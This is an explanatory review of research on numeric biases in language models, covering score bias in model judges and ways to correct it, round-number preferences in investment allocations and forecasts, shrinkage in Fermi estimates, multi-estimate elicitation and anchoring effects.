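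Some answers are off by a round number for reasons other than a preference for round answers. In 32 of 47 wrong answers just past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low, and the last digit of its answers was still correct. If the model had been defaulting to a number it produces often, the last digit would usually have been wrong.

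## Scores given by model judges

A model judge is a language model that rates text, for example by giving a summary a score from 1 to 5. Judges are faster and cheaper than human raters, so researchers often use them to compare models. Many judges have a score bias, a tendency to give certain scores regardless of the text. Because a summary has no single correct score, researchers look for score bias by comparing judges' scores with people's ratings. A judge can have a score bias even when it sees no other scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies a separate effect, in which an earlier score left in the prompt can influence the judge.

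### Reading a score from the probabilities

A judge gives every allowed score a probability. Users can take the most probable score, or they can take the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ y × P(y)

A prior affects the most likely score and the weighted mean differently. Suppose the evidence alone would give the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for a good summary, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a weaker one. The most likely scores are then 5 and 3, and the weighted means are 4.3 and 3.7. A prior that makes 4 five times as likely relative to the other scores changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.68 and 0.23 for the good summary, and 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09 for the weaker one. The most likely score is now 4 for both summaries. Their means are 4.14 and 3.86, so the order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.27.

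The weighted mean can also put texts in the wrong order. If a judge divides its probability for one text equally between 2 and 5, the mean is 3.5, and a preference for 4 doesn't change it because the probability of 4 is zero. A second text with probabilities of 0.7 for 3 and 0.3 for 4 has a mean of 3.3, but the same preference raises it to 3.68, above the first text.

In practice the mean usually works better than the most likely score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, on pairs of replies where people had preferred one. The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama scored replies separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs in one test set. On those pairs, the mean was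 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Users who cannot see the probabilities can average several sampled scores instead. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that these averages agree better with human ratings than scores from greedy decoding.

Asking for a short explanation before the score removes some of this information. On the same test set, the explanation cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 10% of the scale to 4%. When the judges scored replies separately, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean score by an average of 6.5 points, but raised the accuracy of the most probable score by only 1.4.

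*TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can have the same top score. This would be true of an unbiased judge too, so the advantage of the mean is not in itself evidence of a prior.

### What would count as transfer

If a judge gives most translations an 8, it may have a score bias, or most of the translations may deserve an 8. Even a real bias may not come from the preference that a random-number probe measures. Better evidence that this preference carries over to scoring would be that the probe predicts which scores a judge overuses when quality is held fixed. For example, if the probe shows a preference for 4, the judge should give 4 too often both to texts that people rate 3 and to texts that people rate 5. It would also be evidence if subtracting the measured prior brought the judge's scores closer to people's ratings.

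Holding quality fixed is difficult because human ratings are imprecise. The essays that one person ranks in the top fifth include some they overrated, so any second rater will tend to score the group lower. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports this pattern on 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, scored on a 1,000-point scale. On average, model judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. A general preference for middling scores should also have compressed the scale on the four other sets of essays tested, but the judges clearly compressed it in only two, did not in one, and stretched it in the last.

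A correction can bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings without making the judge better at telling good texts from bad ones. For example, moving every score towards the human average lowers mean squared error. Rank correlation is a stricter test because it compares only the order of the texts. If researchers use human ratings to choose the strength of the correction, part of the improvement may come from that choice.

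### Scores before and after instruction tuning

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B as judges. The models rated 1,000 translations in each of seven language pairs, and grammar corrections in three English and Japanese datasets. For each text, Sato and colleagues sampled ten scores from 0 to 9 at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged them.

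The tuned models' scores clustered around 8, while the base models' scores were more varied. The distribution of human ratings differed between language pairs, but the distribution of the tuned models' scores was often similar across pairs, so translation quality probably does not explain the clustering. Scores were more spread out for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, which Sato and colleagues suggest is because tuning data contains less text in these languages. These translations may also have been worse, giving the judges more reason to use low scores.

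Tuned models asked for a random number from a range of about this size usually pick 7, so the judges' preference for 8 could not have been predicted from such requests. This comparison is only indirect, because Sato and colleagues did not ask their own judges for random numbers.

They measured concentration with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0, and a distribution with a sharp peak and a few distant values has a high one. The table shows some of the translation results, with Pearson's correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings.

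| Languages and model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, tuned | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| English–German, Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| English–German, Llama | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Estonian–English, Gemma | −0.11 | 11.64 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Romanian–English, Llama | 0.56 | −1.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
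| Nepali–English, Qwen | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The human ratings for English–German had a kurtosis of 1.48, so the tuned models' scores were far more concentrated than people's. But the tuned models' scores correlated better with human ratings than the base models' did in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. The four exceptions all involved Gemma. For grammar corrections, the tuned models' correlation was higher in eight of 12 cases.

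Tuning raised kurtosis in all 12 grammar comparisons but in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons. Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of score bias because it depends heavily on rare scores far from the average. If 99% of texts get a score of 8 and the rest get 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If 80% get 8 and the rest get 4, it is only 0.25, close to that of a bell curve, even though most texts still get the same score.

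Judges whose scores had higher kurtosis agreed less with people, with a correlation of −0.60 for both tasks. Sato and colleagues conclude that score bias makes judges less accurate, and suggest using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human ratings are available. However, poor accuracy could also cause high kurtosis. A judge that cannot tell good translations from bad ones tends to give them similar scores, so its kurtosis will be high and its correlation with human ratings low even if it has no strong prior.

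### Three ways to reduce the concentration

Sato and colleagues tried to reduce the tuned models' bias on the English–German translations and on one set of English grammar corrections. Raising the temperature spread the scores out but did not reliably improve agreement with people. On the translations, the correlation with human scores was highest at a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three models. Sato and colleagues warn that very high temperatures can reduce accuracy.

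They also reweighted the ten sampled scores for each text. Each sample with score y gets a weight proportional to q(y)/p(y), where p(y) is how often the model gives that score overall and q(y) is how often people give it. Suppose a translation gets nine 8s and one 6, a plain average of 7.8. If the model gives 8 to 60% of texts and people give it to 20%, each 8 has a weight of 1/3. If the model gives 6 to 10% of texts and people give it to 20%, the 6 has a weight of 2. The weighted average is then 7.2.

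This reweighting reduced kurtosis for all four models on the translations, from 52.9 to 3.4 in Mistral's case. But Mistral's correlation with people's scores fell from 0.20 to 0.15, while Llama's rose from 0.35 to 0.38. On the grammar corrections, Mistral's rose from 0.25 to 0.30, but Llama's fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Reweighting cannot produce a score that the model never sampled. If all ten samples are 8, the result is still 8, which may be why the method did not improve Gemma's correlation on the translations.

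Changing the range of the scale worked better, although no range was best for every model. On the translations, Gemma did best with 1–100, Mistral with 1–5, and Llama and Qwen with 0–9. The gains were modest. The 1–100 scale raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, still well below the 0.33 that its base version reached on the 0–9 scale.

### Correcting scores with a random-number probe

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, provide the most direct test of transfer. They measured each judge's number preferences by asking it for random numbers, then subtracted those preferences from its scores.

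They had another model write 100 versions of the request, using the same range as the scoring task, and kept the ten with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most predictable wording. For each version, they divided the probability of each number by the total for all the allowed numbers. The average over the ten versions is P_random(y). If U(y) is the uniform distribution, the correction for the score y is

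B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

The correction is negative for numbers that the model favours and positive for numbers it neglects. Asato and colleagues multiply it by a strength λ and add it to the judge's logits l(y):

P̃(y) = softmax(l(y) + λB(y))

The final score is the weighted mean of P̃. With λ = 1, the method amounts to dividing by the random-number probabilities, as contextual calibration divides by the probabilities for an empty input.

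For example, suppose a judge uses a scale from 0 to 4 and has the following probabilities:

| Score | Random-number probe | B(y) | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, corrected with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.92 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The top score changes from 4 to 3, and the weighted mean falls from 2.98 to 2.40. With λ = 0.5, the mean would be 2.69.

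If the probe measured exactly the prior that affects scoring, the right value of λ would be 1. Asato and colleagues instead chose λ between 0.1 and 1.0 using texts with human ratings, so the method can't be used without some of these ratings. Allowing values up to 10 helped in some cases, but on one task it lowered the average correlation from 38.0 to 31.4. The value that worked best on the texts used to choose λ was often not the best for new texts.

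#### Results for five judges

The judges were the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, together with Prometheus 2 7B. They rated the helpfulness of replies, the coherence of summaries, and the similarity and relatedness of sentence pairs. Asato and colleagues used the probe alone and with the task description before it. The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

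| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Probe alone | Probe with task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Sentence relatedness | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

About four-fifths of the largest gain, from 61.9 to 71.5 on sentence similarity, came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 7.45 to 47.0. Without Llama, the average rose from 75.5 to 77.6, compared with 77.3 for contextual calibration. Qwen and Mistral, which already agreed well with people, improved by half a point or less. Most of the gain on relatedness came from Gemma and Llama, and the other three judges changed by at most 0.2 points.

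The coherence results are more convincing because the probe with the task description improved four of the five judges by 2.6 to 7.2 points. It also cut their average squared error from 2.15 to 1.02, compared with 1.40 for contextual calibration. Across the 20 combinations of judge and task, it raised the rank correlation in 15 and did better than contextual calibration in 12.

Subtracting the measured prior can therefore bring a judge's scores closer to people's ratings, especially if the judge was doing badly. It is less clear that the improvement comes from correcting for the particular scores that the judge tends to give. Asato and colleagues compared their method against no correction, contextual calibration and the reweighting that Sato and colleagues used. They did not test a shuffled version of the same prior, which would have shown whether any correction of similar size could help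 a judge as poor as Llama was on sentence similarity.

#### What the probe measured

With the probe alone, Llama and Prometheus preferred the highest scores, Gemma preferred both the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral tended to give 1, although the last two behaved differently on the 1–5 scale. Ansari found that tuned models almost never chose the ends of a range. The studies used different models and ranges, but part of the disagreement may come from how they treated replies that begin with a word. Ansari left out any case where less than 10% of the probability went to valid numbers. Asato and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the numbers to add up to one and do not mention requiring a minimum total beforehand. If a model nearly always starts with "Sure", the rescaled figures describe only the rare replies that start with a number.

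Adding the task description changed the measured preferences considerably and usually improved the correction. Correcting with the probe alone, which measures number preferences in general, raised the average correlation by only 0.6 points on coherence and 1.8 on relatedness. The prior that matters in scoring therefore seems to depend on the task.

The helpfulness task is evidence against transfer. People gave 4 more often than any other score, but every judge except Prometheus gave 3 to most replies. The probe showed little preference for 3, so the correction made 3 more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor results to the limited ability of the models, whose scores had correlations of no more than 0.21 with people's scores before correction. The wording of the scale may also have contributed, because it defined 3 as a successful reply that "could be slightly more comprehensive",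 which describes almost any good reply. A judge could therefore overuse 3 without having any preference for the number itself.

### Changing the numbers on the scale

Researchers can separate a preference for a number from a preference for its meaning by changing the numbers on a rating scale while keeping the meaning of each point. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models rate 1,600 summaries on scales of 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Each scale has five points, so a judge that scored by meaning would place each summary at the same position on every scale.

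Qwen2.5 7B favoured 2 on both the 0–4 and the 2–6 scales, although 2 is the middle of the first and the bottom of the second. This suggests a preference for the number itself. The choice of scale also affected how well the judges agreed with people about coherence. Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.43 on the 3–7 scale and 0.26 on the 2–6 scale.

Other evidence suggests a preference for a particular level of quality, not just for a particular number. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order of the scoring rules or the labels of the scores did not fundamentally change most judges' score distributions, including one judge's preference for 4. If a judge gives the second-best score just as often when it has a different label, the digit 4 cannot fully explain the preference.

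Newer models' scores also depend on the numbers used in the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score its own answers on many scales, then converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On the scales 1–2, 3–4 and 6–7, between 14% and 16% of scores differed by more than ten points from those on a 0–5 scale. The share was 59% on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 and 82% on one from 6.2 to 7.2.

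A preference for round numbers is one possible explanation. If the judge scored a perfect answer as 7 instead of the maximum of 7.2, the answer would lose 20 points in the conversion. But limits that are not round numbers do not always have this effect. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the share was only 12%.

Some of a model judge's scores change even when the same prompt is repeated. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured this variation and subtracted it when they tested the effect of reversing the scale. On the reversed scale, 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and they converted each score s back to 6 − s. They then compared how often a judge gave the same score after the reversal with how often it did so when they repeated the original prompt.

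On summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but an equivalent score only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4's agreement fell much less, from 86.2% to 81.9%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 90.1% to 65.2%. Across seven judges and five test sets, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations. A preference for particular numbers can cause these drops, but so can a failure to apply the reversed definitions.

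The same study averaged the scores from both directions, which raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, though never by more than 0.04 on its measure of rank correlation. Averaging cannot restore information that a strong preference has removed. If a judge always wrote 4, that would count as a 4 in one direction and a 2 in the other, and every text would average 3. Some of the gain may come simply from combining two scores, which reduces random variation and ties.

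No scale is best for all judges. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 12 people and found the closest overall agreement on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on 0–10, with 0–100 in between. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of dataset and model, and found that each range was the best in at least one combination.

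### Subtracting a smaller model's preferences

Fujinuma also tried to correct the scores with contrastive decoding, which subtracts the log-probabilities of a smaller model from those of the judge:

adjusted score for y = log p_judge(y) − λ log p_small(y)

The method relies on models from the same family having similar biases. Suppose a summary deserves a 5, but both models have a prior that puts 4 ahead of 5 by 2 nats. Reading the summary shifts the judge towards 5 by 1.5 nats and the small model by only 0.2, so the judge still puts 4 ahead by 0.5 nats and the small model by 1.8. Subtracting λ times the small model's margin from the judge's gives −1.3 when λ = 1, so the adjusted score is 5. With λ = 0.1, 4 stays ahead by 0.32 nats.

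Fujinuma chose λ and the small model's temperature separately for each scale, using human ratings of a tenth of the articles. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings of coherence. The small models were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B.

| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, adjusted | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
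| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The largest gain was for Qwen on the 2–6 scale. The adjustment made little difference for Qwen on the usual 1–5 scale and made Llama slightly worse on two scales. In a second test set with more varied tasks, the average gains were only 0.003 for Llama and 0.017 for Qwen.

The small model reads the same summary as the judge, so the method can also subtract useful evidence. When Fujinuma replaced the 3B Qwen model with the 7B version, the correlation on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.470 to 0.282. About 98% of the 3B model's replies contained no usable score, so it was useless as a judge on its own. Its probabilities still favoured some numbers over others, and subtracting them probably removed preferences it shared with the judge but little evidence about the summaries. These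 results support the idea that related models share score biases, but they do not test whether a random-number request can reveal those biases.

### Annotation errors that extra instructions do not correct

Researchers also use models to label text, for example as toxic or not toxic. A model's existing concept of "toxic" may differ from the definition a researcher wants to apply. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, call this concept a prior too, but it differs from an output prior. An output prior favouring the answer "toxic" would affect every text in the same direction, while an unusual concept of toxicity affects only certain kinds of text, such as insults between players of a game.

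One study tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 1,000 texts from each of five toxicity datasets. Each model first labelled the texts without a definition or examples, then again with different kinds of extra help. With this help, the models corrected only 34.8% of their original errors. The figure ranged from 27.8% for Qwen2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B, so larger models were not always easier to correct.

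Errors were harder to correct when the model was confident. The added information corrected 51.8% of errors made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90%. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the datasets or reasonable disagreements about toxicity, and a better prompt should not be expected to change those.

Extra instructions also made some correct answers wrong. Average accuracy rose from 80.3% without help to 82.0% with the dataset's own definition, the most effective kind of help. Fixing a third of the errors would have raised accuracy by nearly seven points if no correct answers had become wrong.

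Casanova and colleagues measured a model's own idea of toxicity by asking it to explain the concept and calculating how similar its explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). This is evidence that the models' existing concepts matter, but a more capable model might both explain the concept better and label texts better.

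The models' labels changed with the definition they were given. When Casanova and colleagues supplied definitions from other datasets, models given narrow definitions of hate speech labelled too few texts as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With a broad definition from gaming, they labelled too many, by 13 points. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate that the definition was the wrong one.

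## Estimates, allocations and forecasts

In many applied questions, a model can choose from far more numbers than the few scores on a judge's scale. It might estimate what share of a portfolio should go into bonds, how many people work in a city, or how likely a ceasefire is. A preference for certain numbers could affect these answers too, for example by turning 23% into 25%. Researchers have mostly looked for such preferences in the answers, without measuring them separately with a probe.

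### Round numbers in investment advice

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models act as financial advisers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each model read 1,000 invented client profiles listing details such as age, income, debt and attitude to risk. For each client, it chose from 20 kinds of investment and set the percentage to put in each, totalling 100.

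The prompt did not ask for round numbers, but between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5. If p is this share, Ross and Lo measure the excess as

b = (p − 0.20) / 0.80

because one whole number in five is a multiple of 5. If 60% of the percentages were multiples of 5, b would be 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. The four models scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and GPT-4o used multiples of 5 almost without exception. The index slightly exaggerates the number of separate choices, because the percentages must add up to 100. If all but one of them are multiples of 5, the last one has to be too.

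Ross and Lo also ran a version in which the models had to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before answering. The share of multiples of 5 fell to 63–69% in the three GPT-5.4 models, and b fell to 0.54–0.61. In GPT-4o, the share fell only from 100% to 96%. Diversification alone does not explain the drop. Searching made the models spread the money over more investments, which could have produced smaller and less round percentages, but GPT-4o's portfolios became more diversified than any other model's while its rounding changed least. The search results may have put unrounded figures into the prompt, but Ross and Lo did not test this.

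This rounding may not be a bias. People also tend to give percentages in round numbers, and readers usually take a round figure as approximate. Ross and Lo point out that no single allocation is correct, because the best one depends on disputed assumptions about returns and risk. Rounding to the nearest 5 moves a holding by at most 2.5 points, which is probably less than the disagreement between two competent advisers. An allocation of 23.7% would suggest more precision than the advice has. Rounding matters more for small holdings, since 2% would have to become 0% or 5%.

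The models use little of each client's profile, which is probably a bigger problem for clients. Ross and Lo fitted statistical models that predicted each allocation from the profile. For the share in equities, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5.4. This narrow use of the profile is not an output prior, because the share still changes with the client.

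### The request changes which numbers models favour

The pattern in the advice is nearly the opposite of what Ansari found with random-number requests, where tuned models avoided multiples of 10. Ansari tested small, open models, while Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI's, so some of the difference could come from the models.

However, both studies tested GPT-4o. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, so at most 22% of its answers were multiples of 5. In the investment task, practically all its answers were multiples of 5. The two studies may have used different versions and settings of GPT-4o, and a portfolio has to add up to 100, but neither seems likely to cause such a large difference.

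The more likely reason is that a round number looks too deliberate to be random but looks normal in a list of percentages. In the survey that Coronado-Blázquez describes, people guessed that 37 and 73, rather than multiples of 10, would be the least popular choices, which suggests that people avoid round numbers without noticing.

As with counting, the numbers a model gives when asked to pick at random are a poor guide to the numbers it gives most often in the task. Asato and colleagues used a random-number probe to correct judges' scores, but correcting allocations in the same way, by dividing by the probe's results, would make multiples of 10 even more common in the advice.

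### Round numbers in forecasts

Forecasts of events are also percentages, but researchers can measure their accuracy once the outcomes are known. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a simple forecasting prompt. One told the model not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers" in its predictions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B each answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024.

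The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The instruction about round numbers raised the score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Schoenegger and colleagues did not report how many forecasts were round, so the instruction may not have changed how often the models rounded.

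Even if it did, this test could not have detected the benefit. For an event with probability p and a forecast f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast. Rounding a correct forecast to the nearest 5 points adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, and about 0.0002 on average. Rounding to the nearest 10 adds about 0.0008 on average. The standard error in the experiment was about 0.005, many times larger. If the instruction did raise the score by 0.011, something other than a change in rounding must have caused most of the rise. The Brier score also gives little penalty to the rounding error that matters most, a forecast of 0% for an event with a real 2% risk.

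The most common forecasts were close to 50%, which is often a sensible answer to the many questions that asked whether a temperature, share price or interest rate would be higher a week later. These forecasts therefore don't necessarily show a preference for the middle of the scale. With the basic prompt, forecasts were on average 13.4 points away from 50%. An instruction to reason in a Bayesian way increased this distance to 19.9 points and made the Brier score worse by 0.030. Step-by-step reasoning increased it to 17.2 points without making the forecasts less accurate, so moving away from 50% was not harmful in itself.

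### Estimates pulled towards the middle

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate was ten times too high, and −1 means ten times too low.

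All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. In a straight-line fit, the error, measured in powers of ten, fell by 0.21 to 0.48 for every tenfold increase in the true value and typically crossed zero at about two million (10^6.3). For example, a model with a slope of −0.3 and that crossing point would estimate a true value of one thousand as about ten thousand, and one billion as about 150 million.

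Half of the answers to the Fermi questions were wrong by a factor of more than 70. Preferences for particular digits cannot explain errors this large. The preference for small first digits that Shao and colleagues found in arithmetic would change an estimate by less than a factor of ten if the number of digits stayed the same.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether averaging several answers removes the error. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

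error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error that all its answers to one question share, and u is the remaining error, which varies from answer to answer. If c has variance A and u has variance B, the average of N answers has an error variance of A + B/N, so averaging reduces only the part that comes from u.

In the typical model, A made up 90.6% of the total. Averaging 30 answers divides only the other 9.4% by 30, which leaves 90.9% of the original total. In practice, groups of 30 copies of one model reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%, and never by more than 5.4%. Independent and unbiased answers with the same spread of errors would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

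The pull towards the middle explained a median of only 17% of A, with a range of 6% to 29%. The rest came from misjudging particular questions, and different models tended to misjudge the same ones. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the general trend, two models' errors correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Similar training text or properties of the questions could cause this. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

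Combining different models therefore helped only a little. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than single-model teams, but none of the 4,928 mixed teams tested was significantly better than the best single-model team. When models could see one another's answers and revise their own, disagreement within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error did not change. The prompts asked the models to reason in writing, but their built-in reasoning modes were switched off, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

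### When a pull towards the middle is sound

Underestimating large quantities and overestimating small ones looks like a mistake, but an ideal estimator would do the same under uncertainty. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose the logarithms of the quantities have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and the estimator has a noisy impression y of each one, with an error variance of σ². If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

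w·y + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The noisier the impression, the closer the estimate should be to the mean. For example, let m = 6, τ² = 4 and σ² = 2 on a log10 scale, so that w is 2/3. For a true value of 10^9, the estimates average 10^8, ten times too low. For a true value of 10^3, they average 10^4, ten times too high. Yet shrinkage lowers the average squared error from 2 to 1.33. The average signed error (estimate minus true value) falls by a third of a power of ten for each tenfold increase in the true value, which is within the range that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

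To test whether a model shrinks its estimates too much, researchers can group questions by the model's estimate instead of by the true value. If the quantities the model puts at 10^8 average 10^8 on the logarithmic scale, the shrinkage is right. If they average 10^9, it is too strong. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction to questions with known answers and tested it on others. It removed the models' overall bias but did not reduce the errors on individual questions. If the models had shrunk their estimates far too much, the correction would have reduced those errors by stretching the estimates, so most of the shrinkage was probably reasonable.

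The centre also seems to depend on the kind of question. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, where the true answers ranged from 13 to 382, the error crossed zero at about 800 instead of two million. Fifteen questions are too few to locate the centre precisely, but such a large difference is hard to reconcile with a fixed centre.

Some models make the opposite mistake when they forecast a series of values, and shrink too little. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models a series in which each value is a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous value, plus random noise:

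x(t) = μ + ρ·x(t − 1) + noise

If a series has a mean (μ) of 0, a persistence (ρ) of 0.5 and a last value of 10, the best forecast of the next value is 5. A forecaster who believes that ρ is 0.8 would predict 8. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated ρ in this way, as people do, while larger models from the same period came close to the correct value. Because this error pushes forecasts away from the mean, the tendency towards the middle does not appear in all numeric tasks.

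### Asking for several estimates

A user can ask for several estimates in one reply and average them, instead of collecting separate answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five estimates with weights that added up to 1. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was given a character sketch of a keen birdwatcher and estimated how likely he was to be a lorry driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average was 1.9%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%.

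The main experiments used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Only one of the 45 statistical tests that Jhang specified in advance showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and that effect was harmful. Jhang told the models that an outcome had occurred and then asked how probable it was, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answer 10.7 percentage points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer 4.2 points closer.

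The harm may occur because estimates close to a limit can spread in only one direction. For example, estimates of 100%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 82% average 93%, although the correct answer is 100%. This cannot be the only effect, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved.

In a later experiment, Jhang tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights raised the error by 2.0 to 3.9 points on three measures. For the same five estimates, using a weighted average instead of a plain one changed the error by less than 0.1 points. The increase in error therefore came from the estimates that models wrote when asked for weights, not from the averaging.

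The order of the estimates may matter too. In a pilot with four stories that required combining a base rate with new evidence, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave one answer, 19.3 when it gave five, and 7.3 when it gave a single estimate first and then five more in ascending order. Qwen3-8B's average errors in the same three conditions were 29.9, 18.3 and 14.8 points. Four stories are too few to show that giving a single estimate first helps in general.

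Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the Brier score rose by 0.033 when they told models to generate five candidate forecasts and select one, the largest deterioration among their 37 prompts. Five estimates in one reply come from the same model with the same information, so they probably share much of their error, as the answers to the Fermi questions did.

### Irrelevant numbers as a test of certainty

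Researchers can test how firmly a model holds an answer by adding an irrelevant number to the prompt. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the irrelevant number an anchor.

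In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) placed anchor sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 79" before factual questions. They tested three versions each of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B: a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each of 50 questions, they computed the probabilities of nine possible answers with no anchor, a low anchor and a high anchor. They measured an anchor's effect as the total variation distance between the probabilities with and without it.

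Models shifted their estimates less after seeing an anchor if they had already given one answer a high probability. An increase of one standard deviation in this certainty was associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for certainty, the accuracy of the original estimate made no significant difference, so anchors shifted confident wrong estimates about as much as confident right ones. The link with certainty was stronger in the trained versions than in the base models. A replication with 99 questions gave the same main results.

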